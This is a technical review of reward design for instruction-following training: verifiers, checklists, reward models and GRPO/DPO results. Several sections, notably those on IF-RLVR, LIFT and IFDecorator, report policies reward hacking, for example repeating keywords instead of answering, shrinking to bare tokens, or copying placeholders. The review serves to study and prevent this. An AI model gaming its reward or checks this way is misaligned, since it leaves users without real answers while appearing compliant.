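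Peng and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter critic for VERIF. They gathered about 130,000 pairs of instructions and answers and had QwQ-32B write a step-by-step verification of each. They don't mention filtering these verifications, so the critic probably learned some of QwQ-32B's mistakes. They also don't report how often the critic's verdicts are right. They tested the critic by using it to train a policy, which scored 80.0% on IFEval under strict scoring, compared with 84.5% for a policy trained with QwQ-32B.

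The small critic used about a twelfth of the processor time that QwQ-32B did. QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds on eight H800 graphics processors to judge a batch of 512 answers, which was roughly 80% of the time for a training step. The small critic took 120 seconds on one processor.

### Code for hard constraints, a judge for soft ones

VERIF checks hard constraints with code and soft constraints with a language-model judge. When the researchers build the training data, a language model writes a function to check each hard constraint, and the researchers tag the soft constraints for the judge. During training, the program runs the functions, and the judge checks all the soft constraints in a single call.

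Using code to check hard constraints and a language-model judge to check soft ones requires sorting the constraints first, and format constraints are difficult to classify. Code can easily confirm that an answer is valid JSON, but not that a report has a sensible hierarchy of headings. Peng and colleagues list format among the hard constraints when they explain the method, but among the soft ones when they describe the data. By the second definition, 77.7% of their training constraints are soft, so the judge still does most of the checking.

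The table compares the methods on IFBench (Tsinghua) before any policy was trained. "Hard" means the rejected answer broke only hard constraints, and "soft" means it broke only soft ones.

| Method | Hard | Soft | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Judge only (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

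Several of these scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, almost certainly because ties counted as failures. Peng and colleagues don't state how they scored ties, but code usually can't detect a soft violation and so gives both answers the same score. If a tie earned half a point, code alone would have scored about 50% on soft constraints instead of 13.2%.

Judges in the earlier reward-agent tests seem to have received half credit for ties, because o3-mini's 81.9% on 47 pairs corresponds to 38.5 correct choices. The hybrid's score of 58.1% therefore doesn't establish that it is worse than ArmoRM, which scored 62.8%. A scalar reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so it gets some pairs right by chance where the hybrid ties. With half credit for ties, the hybrid would score between 58%, if all its failures were wrong rankings, and 79%, if they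 were all ties. Publishing the share of ties would show whether the hybrid's adjusted score is above ArmoRM's.

The advantage of combining the methods doesn't depend on the tie rule. The hybrid performs as well as code on hard constraints and as well as the judge on soft ones. Its remaining failures on soft constraints come from the judge, so a better judge would reduce them. Adding a quality score, as the reward agent does, would also break the ties, but in favor of the better-written answer, which may not be the compliant one.

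### Averaging or multiplying the verdicts

Suppose a user writes: "Explain tides to a nervous ten-year-old in under 100 words, without the word 'gravity', and compare them to something at home." The word limit and the forbidden word are hard constraints. One function splits the answer at spaces and checks for fewer than 100 pieces, and another searches for "gravity". The comparison and a tone suited to the child are soft constraints, which the language-model judge evaluates together.

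VERIF then reduces the four constraints to two verdicts. The code verdict is 1 only if the answer meets both hard constraints, and the judge's verdict is 1 only if it meets both soft ones. The reward is either the average of the two verdicts or their product. IF-Critic instead judges each constraint separately and averages the verdicts.

| Constraints broken | Code | Judge | Average of two | Product | Average of four |
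|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Gravity" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "Gravity" and word limit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Gravity" and tone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under VERIF's average, an answer that already violates a constraint by containing "gravity" loses no more reward for exceeding the word limit, but loses all its remaining reward if the tone is wrong. Averaging the four verdicts lowers the reward equally for either second violation. The product gives zero to any answer that violates a constraint.

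If the judge gives a false pass to an answer whose only violation is its tone, all three rules give the answer the full reward of 1. Without the mistake, the average of two would be 0.5, the average of four 0.75 and the product 0, so the error is largest for the product. If the answer also contains "gravity", the same false pass raises the average of two from 0 to 0.5 and the average of four from 0.5 to 0.75. The product stays at 0 because the code has caught the other violation.

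To see the effect over many answers, let p be the share of violations that a verifier passes and q the share of met constraints that it fails, and suppose that it checks n constraints separately and its errors are independent. On average, an answer that breaks one constraint then scores lower than a fully compliant one by

$$\text{average: } \frac{1-p-q}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{product: } (1-p-q)(1-q)^{n-1}$$

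With four constraints and no errors, the penalties are 0.25 and 1. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.05, close to the rough estimates for Gemini 3 Pro on IF-RewardBench, they shrink to 0.14 and 0.47. If a developer adds the result to a quality score, as the reward agent does, a penalty of 0.14 could easily be too small, and the developer would have to give the constraint checks more weight.

Multiplying the verdicts on separate constraints has a drawback in GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If there are six constraints and each is met half the time, independently of the others, an answer meets all six only 1.6% of the time. In a group of 16, there is then a 78% chance that no answer meets all six, so every answer gets zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A faulty checking function that fails every answer also makes every reward zero. If the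 developer averages the verdicts instead, the faulty function lowers every reward by the same amount, and the deduction cancels out when GRPO compares the answers.

Peng and colleagues chose averaging for VERIF and don't report results for multiplication. A developer could also start with averaging and switch to multiplication once most groups contain at least one fully compliant answer.

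## Selection and training with rewards that do not check constraints

Suppose a user asks for an explanation in under 100 words, and the policy writes two answers within the limit and two over it. A reward model that ignores the limit scores the compliant answers 1.0 and 1.4 and the longer, fuller ones 2.0 and 1.6 (these numbers are also invented). The group's mean score is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.36, which gives the GRPO advantages in the table. The last two columns show what happens if a developer adds 1 point for compliance.

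| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, plain | 1.0 | −1.39 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Compliant, better | 1.4 | −0.28 | 2.4 | +1.41 |
| Too long, best written | 2.0 | +1.39 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Too long, weaker | 1.6 | +0.28 | 1.6 | −1.41 |

With the original scores, training makes both violations more likely and both compliant answers less likely. With the bonus, training makes the better compliant answer more likely and the weaker violation less likely, but the best-written violation and the plain compliant answer tie at the group's mean, so training doesn't push either one up or down. In this group, any bonus above 1 point gives both compliant answers positive advantages and both violations negative ones. With 2 points, the advantages are +0.69 for the plain compliant answer, +1.24 for the better one, −0.69 for the best-written violation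 and −1.24 for the weaker one.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A poor reward model does limited damage in best-of-N selection because selection doesn't change the policy. In the group above, best-of-N would return the answer that scored 2.0, but that choice would not make the next user's answers worse.

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict performance at this kind of selection. They had an early version of Tulu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including IFEval, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the answers it picked. The correlation with IFEval alone was lower, so a developer who chooses a reward model by its average score learns less about how it handles constraints than the 0.87 suggests. IFEval results also correlated relatively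 weakly with results on the other tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and programming, so picking compliant answers seems to be a partly separate ability.

The researchers used a weak policy because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

Wen and colleagues measured compliance directly in a best-of-8 study. For each of 300 fresh prompts from a chat service, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers, and annotators marked which constraints each answer met. Fifteen judges and reward models then picked the best answer. For some of these judges and reward models, the table gives the share of constraints that their chosen answers met, next to their scores on Precise IF.

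| Model | Precise IF | Picked by ranking whole answers | Picked by checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.1% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 81.7% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.8% | 80.4% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.1% | 79.6% | 81.1% |

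Wen and colleagues don't give a figure for random selection, but the bottom row is a fair substitute because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's whole-answer rankings on IF-RewardBench had zero correlation with the human rankings. If random selection meets about 80% of constraints, Skywork's choices avoid about 10% of the violations that random selection would leave, and GPT-5 mini's avoid about 30%. No selector could avoid all of them, because one language model wrote all eight answers and they may all break the same constraint.

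Skywork has the fourth-highest Precise IF score of the 15 models but ranks eighth in best-of-8 selection. There it is level with Qwen3-32B, which scored 26 points lower on Precise IF. With 300 prompts, differences of about a point mean little, but the gap between Skywork and GPT-5 mini is less likely to be noise.

Eight of the twelve general models picked better answers here without a checklist, although checklists usually improved the rankings on IF-RewardBench. A likely reason is that several answers often tie for the top checklist score, in which case Wen and colleagues averaged their quality. Comparing whole answers in pairs usually produces a single winner, but again uses more model calls.

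### Benchmark scores and PPO results

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 of their reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, and started each run from the same early version of Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine general tests before this training. The reward models all used the same tokenizer as the policy but differed in base model and training data.

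| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu, low-scoring | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very bad reward model produced a bad policy, so RewardBench 2 is useful for ruling out reward models. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point lead on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

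Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to mismatches between the reward model and the PPO setup. A reward model worked better when it came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on the kind of prompts used in PPO. The researchers repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained. RewardBench and PPE scores likewise failed to predict the PPO results.

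The Llama-based reward models were the best of all 17 at picking among answers by this same starting policy, so they could judge Tulu's ordinary answers well. Their judgments probably got worse once training changed the answers. The size of the score gaps could also matter, because PPO uses the distances between scores, while best-of-N uses only their order.

This evidence about constraints is indirect because the published results are averages over nine tests, and a policy could improve at mathematics while getting worse at following word limits. Still, the results weaken the case for choosing a reward model by its Precise IF score alone and expecting a more compliant policy.

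### A large fall in compliance after RLHF

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, gives constraint-following results from before and after RLHF. The scalar reward model had 72 billion parameters, was trained on 82,000 general preference pairs, and scored 95.2% on the original RewardBench. NVIDIA's researchers used it to train three policies with GRPO for about 800 steps, without a KL penalty. All three improved greatly on Arena-Hard, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to difficult user requests, but their IFEval scores fell by 14 to 21 points.

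| Policy | Arena-Hard | IFEval (strict) | IFBench (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, always reasons first | 71.7 → 89.9 | 66.3 → 45.5 | 23.2 → 23.9 |
| 8B, reasoning optional | 70.0 → 90.1 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| 14B, always reasons first | 76.9 → 93.1 | 69.8 → 56.2 | 24.3 → 25.6 |

This is the pattern in the word-limit example on a large scale. The researchers give two explanations: the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, so the new behavior carried over, and the reward model encouraged qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints.

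Neither explains why IFBench scores rose slightly. RLHF also made the policies less repetitive and long-winded, which may have helped on harder prompts where they used to ramble, but may have hurt on IFEval prompts that set a minimum length. A breakdown by constraint type would show whether the losses came from length constraints, formatting constraints or constraints of every type.

The same training run did enforce one rule. If a prompt was entirely in English and the answer contained text in another language, the answer's reward was set to the lowest score in the batch minus 10, so high quality in other respects could not offset the penalty. The researchers could do this because a program can detect the violation, but they did not do the same for the constraints in users' prompts.

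They suggested that a large generative reward model might handle constraints better. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later system that used such a model, and RLHF had a negligible effect on its instruction-following scores. But the developers also moved constraint training from after RLHF to before it, so this result can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

### Preference training that raised compliance

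Preference training doesn't always reduce compliance. Pyatkin and colleagues report that Tulu 3 8B's scores rose after DPO on preference pairs, from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval and from 20.7 to 25.5 on IFBench (Ai2). Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat answers, rose from 12.4 to 33.5, so in this case the model's answers became both better liked and more compliant.

The gain on IFEval is about 45 of its 541 prompts, far too many to be luck, so training on general preferences evidently helped the model follow constraints. The gain on IFBench is about 14 of 300 prompts and less certain. In a separate experiment, DPO on pairs labelled by checking programs raised the same starting model's IFEval score by only 4 points. That experiment used different prompts and a different number of pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that general preferences are better than program labels for training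 a model to follow constraints.

Differences in preference data and algorithm may explain why one policy gained 8 points on IFEval while others lost 14 to 21. A dataset in which many pairs differ in compliance should give better results. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, and its loss compares the policy with its starting point throughout training. Nemotron's GRPO runs kept generating new answers and moving the policy towards those that scored highest, with no KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point. Training one policy by both methods on the same preference pairs would show how much the algorithm matters.

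### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varies only the source of the preference labels, with the same algorithm and prompts throughout. The researchers sampled two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 130,000 WildChat requests. In each version of the experiment, a different method chose the better answer, and the researchers then trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

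For the checklist version, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used several answers of varying quality to a request to generate yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. It gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored each answer on each question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could also check the question, they averaged its result (0 or 100) with the model's score. The final score was the weighted average across all questions. The researchers kept the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), though the training step is DPO.

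In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied the checklist. To stop this, the researchers added one item to every checklist, asking whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone.

The alternatives to RLCF were two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. Two other alternatives, a judge with four fixed criteria and ordinary fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, did not match RLCF on constraints. InFoBench and FollowBench test constraints, as IFEval does, but include soft ones. The FollowBench column gives the average share of prompts on which the policy met every constraint, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

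| Source of labels | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

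Both reward models lowered strict IFEval and FollowBench scores but raised InFoBench scores. Skywork's labels gave the best results on the two general tests. Only the checklist version did not lower the score on any test, although its gain on strict IFEval was at most one prompt. The researchers report moderate variation in IFEval scores between training runs, so the IFEval differences of 2 points or less could be noise.

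On IFEval, the policy trained on Skywork's labels lost 4.5 points under strict scoring but gained slightly under loose scoring, which ignores bold and italic marks and an extra first or last line. Many of the new violations were therefore probably decorative additions, such as an introductory sentence where the user had dictated the opening words. A general reward model tends to score such additions highly. On FollowBench, though, the policy's main loss was on content constraints, which limit what an answer may cover or require it to consider a further point. Its score on these fell from 60.0% to 52.8%, while that of the policy trained on checklists rose to 66.4%.

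RLCF relies on a judge ten times the size of the policy, but size alone doesn't explain the gains. Training with the same judge and no checklist made the policy worse on nearly every test. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave the garbled text zero. The way the checklists are written also matters. When the judge wrote them from the request alone, without seeing any answers, the policy's strict IFEval score fell to 69.5.

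The order was reversed on the original RewardBench, where Skywork was well ahead of the checklist scores in every category with results for both. A reward model can therefore agree better with general preferences and still produce a policy that breaks more constraints.

The paper's title claims more than its two reward models can support. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked only 54% of the IFEval pairs in PPE correctly, close to chance, so it was a poor choice for teaching constraints. The newer Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B is much better at Precise IF and might have done less harm. RLCF's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also depended on the starting policy. When the researchers started from the base Qwen2.5-7B instead, RLCF raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8.

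The other drawback is computing time, since scoring all the answers took about four days on eight H100 graphics processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half with little loss on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Training only for correct answers

If a reward depends only on the final answer to a math problem, polished writing can't raise it, but violating a constraint can't lower it either. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied how training with such rewards affects compliance with constraints. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three program-checked constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to each of 420 math problems. The best of 23 reasoning models available at the time, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on 50.7% of problems.

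The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 models. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a reward for correct answers raised its average on math tests from 13.6% to 28.4%, but lowered the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint from 16.0% to 10.5%. When they first trained it to imitate another model's long solutions and then used GRPO, this share fell to 7.6%. With GRPO alone, the other three models lost 2 points or less (at most eight problems), but they had started at 10% or below, so their shares could not fall much further.

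Longer reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues continued training a small reasoning model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, its compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.0%, but its math score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With about 8,000 tokens, its math score rose to 39.8% and its compliance fell to 14.3%. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the user's constraint and the final answer. In support of this, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, though it lowered the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%.

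A later study, *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect on average compliance, with a caveat. The researchers trained two models on math problems with a reward for correct answers, then sampled 32 answers to each prompt in IFEval and IFBench (Ai2). The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model and test | Average compliance | Prompts with at least one compliant answer in 32 |
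|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

On prompts where the policy had sometimes complied, it tended to end up always or never complying. The higher averages don't directly contradict MathIF, because these tests contain ordinary requests, whereas in MathIF the model must follow a constraint while solving a hard problem. Wei and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the result was the same for both models and both tests.

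The second column matters for correcting the policy later. Suppose the policy complies 60% of the time on one prompt and 20% on another, and training changes these rates to 90% and 1%. Average compliance rises from 40% to 45.5%. But on the second prompt, a set of 32 samples now contains a compliant answer only about 27% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would usually have none to select. For a GRPO group of eight samples, the chance is under 8%, so a new reward for compliance would rarely have a compliant answer to reinforce.

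## Training experiments with constraint checks as the reward

A developer can also use the constraint checks as the whole reward. The tides prompt sets a 100-word limit and bans bullet points and the word "gravity". The plain answer and the single word "Tides" both follow these rules, so both get the full reward, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. Training with such rewards has raised compliance sharply but has often made answers worse, and several groups have since looked for ways to protect response quality.

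### IF-RLVR

Pyatkin and colleagues developed IF-RLVR, which applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to instruction following. They took requests from the public training data of Tülu 3 and appended one or more constraints to each, up to six in some runs. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types they wrote for training. They used a list of conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

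One prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. It also demands at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. A function checks each constraint, and the reward is the sum

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets constraint i and 0 if it does not, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight. If both are 1 throughout, an answer that meets three constraints out of four earns 3 points. This partial credit lets a policy learn from a hard prompt even when none of its answers meets every constraint. GRPO then compares 16 answers per prompt.

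| Starting policy | IFEval | IFBench (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | – → 87.8 | – → 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | – → 88.2 | – → 54.1 |

Tülu's gain on IFBench is about 57 of the 300 prompts, far too many to be due to chance. The raw models did even better there, but they also reasoned before answering and could write five times as many tokens, so starting from a raw model may not be why they did better.

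### Constraints outside the training set

Tülu improved on IFBench, whose 58 constraint types did not appear in training, so the policy did more than memorize a list of rules. Its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on rules about individual words, from 13.3 to 36.7 on rules about sentences, and from 35.2 to 64.3 on format rules. Counting improved less, from 45.3 to 53.1. However, the same researchers wrote IFTrain and IFBench, and they designed IFTrain to teach skills such as copying and counting that IFBench also tests.

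Training on more varied prompts improved results. Prompts with up to five or six constraints worked best, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training set raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers inside the constraints. In one run, the policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Policies trained on a range separate from the test range consistently scored lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. A developer should therefore vary the numbers in training constraints as well as their types.

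### DPO on code-verified pairs

The same checking functions can label preference pairs for DPO. To compare DPO with training that uses the checks as the reward, Pyatkin and colleagues had five language models answer prompts with up to five constraints. They paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. They found such a pair for 31,751 prompts and trained on these prompts with each method.

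| Starting policy | IFEval at start | After DPO | After GRPO | IFBench at start | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval. Its lead on IFBench was about ten prompts for one policy and four for the other, which could be due to chance.

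Models rarely give fully compliant answers to difficult prompts, which limits what DPO can learn. The five models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of prompts. Of their fully compliant answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five, so the DPO pairs came mostly from easy prompts.

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness when the policy itself generated the pairs. They sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 3,625 difficult instructions. The model gave both a passing and a failing answer for only 20% of the instructions, and DPO lowered its IFEval score slightly, from 72.6% to 71.5%. Their method, which uses GRPO, reached 83.7% when trained on the same instructions.

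### Compliant answers that ignore the task

IF-RLVR lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, the test of general chat answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points. When GPT-4.1 rated answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints deleted, it scored the policy's earlier answers higher than its later ones.

Some of the later answers made no attempt at the task. One over-trained policy answered the flower-shop question by repeating the required keywords in bold over and over, and never mentioned a price. This satisfies the keyword and highlighting rules, and enough repetition also satisfies the minimum length.

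Without a minimum length, policies can drift towards very short answers. Suppose each word has a 0.5% chance of breaking some rule. A 100-word answer then passes about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰), and a 10-word answer about 95%. Shorter answers therefore earn the reward more often, even though the checks don't reward brevity directly.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at AI21 Labs trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. After 180 steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer to their validation prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. Some answers contained only the tokens that a constraint required.

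### A preference score as a gate

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model, trained on ordinary preferences, which scores every answer that has earned a positive reward from the checks. If V is the reward from the checks and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7 \\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V\le 0 \end{cases}$$

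Three answers to the request "Explain tides without the word 'gravity'" show the effect (the scores are invented). A plain answer passes the check and scores 8, so its reward is 2. The single word "Tides" also passes but scores 2, so its reward is 0.5. A polished answer scores 9 but contains "gravity", so V is 0 and the reward is 0.

With several constraints, the gate can give a higher reward to an answer that violates one than to an answer that meets them all. If the user also sets a word limit and each constraint is worth 1 point, the polished answer gets a V of 1 for meeting the limit, and its score of 9 raises its final reward to 2. A fully compliant answer with a score of 6 gets a V of 2 but a final reward of 1.5. The gate adds 1.5 points more for a high preference score than for a low one, while meeting a constraint adds only 1 point. Opening the gate only to answers that meet every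 constraint would prevent a violating answer from getting the higher reward.

| Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFEval | IFBench (Ai2) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks with gate | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gate recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The gate may not explain all of the difference, because the gated run also used 8 answers per prompt instead of 16, and the published scores come from step 1,100, while a typical run lasted about 2,000 steps.

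The threshold of 7 is roughly this reward model's average score, and another reward model would need a different threshold. A single threshold also suits some prompts better than others, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the general level of scores for each prompt. If every answer to a prompt scores high, even poor answers may exceed 7. The gate also has no effect on a GRPO group whose answers are all compliant and fall on the same side of the threshold.

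### Intent checks and trap instructions

To protect quality in IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues use a language-model judge to identify what the user wanted and check whether the answer provides it. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes this intent check and every constraint check, whether by code or by judge, and 0 otherwise. If the user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, the literal answer "<<title>>" passes a pattern check but fails the intent check.

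Because this rule gives no partial credit, a prompt that the policy never satisfies produces no learning signal. Guo and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each candidate instruction eight times and kept only the instructions on which it passed one to four times. Without the filter against impossible instructions, the 7-billion-parameter policy's final IFEval score was 79.1%, compared with 83.7% with the filter.

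Reward hacking was measured with trap instructions written to invite a shortcut and programs that detect it. The programs check for four patterns: a copied placeholder such as "<<title>>", a list of dummy entries, trivial repetition such as "p p p", and section markers copied without content. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the answer matches at least one pattern. The result is not used in the reward, so training does not directly push the policy to evade the traps.

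With the intent check, the hack rate fell from 14.5% to 7.6%. When code checks alone supplied the reward, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%, and a KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not prevent high rates. The policy trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.4% for the best policy trained with it, so ranking by IFEval alone would have put the policy with more hacking first.

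The traps detect only shortcuts that the researchers had already seen, so a low hack rate doesn't rule out others. General abilities held up well, and the 7-billion-parameter policy's score on FollowBench rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. However, its score on the benchmark's content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. That drop is only about 11 answers in 125, but it matters because an intent check should protect content.

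### CALIF

An October 2026 method tries to preserve quality without a judge or a reward model. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, call it CALIF, for calibrated likelihood. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given both the request and the constraints is proportional to the product of two factors:

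$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\; p(y\mid x)\; p(c\mid x,y)$$

The constant of proportionality is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The verifiers approximate p(c | x, y), the probability that the answer satisfies the constraints. p(y | x) is the probability of the answer as a reply to the request alone. IF-RLVR rewards only compliance with the constraints and leaves out p(y | x), so nothing pushes the policy toward answers that fit the request.

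To estimate the missing factor, the researchers use the policy as it was before training, π_ref. They give it the request without the constraints and average the log-probability that it assigns to each token of the answer:

$$\ell(y;x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The average departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the sum. But every extra token lowers the sum, so rewarding it would favor short answers.

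Adding this likelihood directly to the reward creates a new shortcut: the model can raise its reward by writing repetitive text, which is easy to predict. On Qwen3-1.7B, this bonus lengthened the average answer from 485 tokens to 1,677 and lowered its quality rating from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10.

CALIF therefore rewards only likelihoods within a range. Before training, π_ref answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, both measured against the request alone, are ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. If ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, an answer with likelihood ℓ earns

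$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0 \\ v+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le \ell\le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1 \end{cases}$$

where v is the share of constraints met and α is a bonus of 0.1. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and an answer earns v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9 for the tides request that bans "gravity". A compliant explanation with a likelihood of −1.2 gets a reward of 1.1. A list of keywords with a likelihood of −5 gets 1, and a compliant answer that repeats one phrase, with a likelihood of −0.3, gets 0. An explanation that contains "gravity" has a v of 0 and also gets 0.

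GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the small difference between 1.1 and 1 when one answer in a group earns 1 and the rest earn 1.1. In a group with rewards of 1.1, 1.0, 0 and 0, however, the keyword list gets +0.90, almost as much as the explanation's +1.09. The bonus should therefore have the most effect once the policy usually complies. This may be why Yoon and colleagues found that quality held up with bonuses from 0.001 to 1.

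They tested CALIF on Tülu 3 8B DPO and on two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of answers to the IFBench (Ai2) prompts from 1 to 10 without seeing the constraints. The averages over the five settings were:

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

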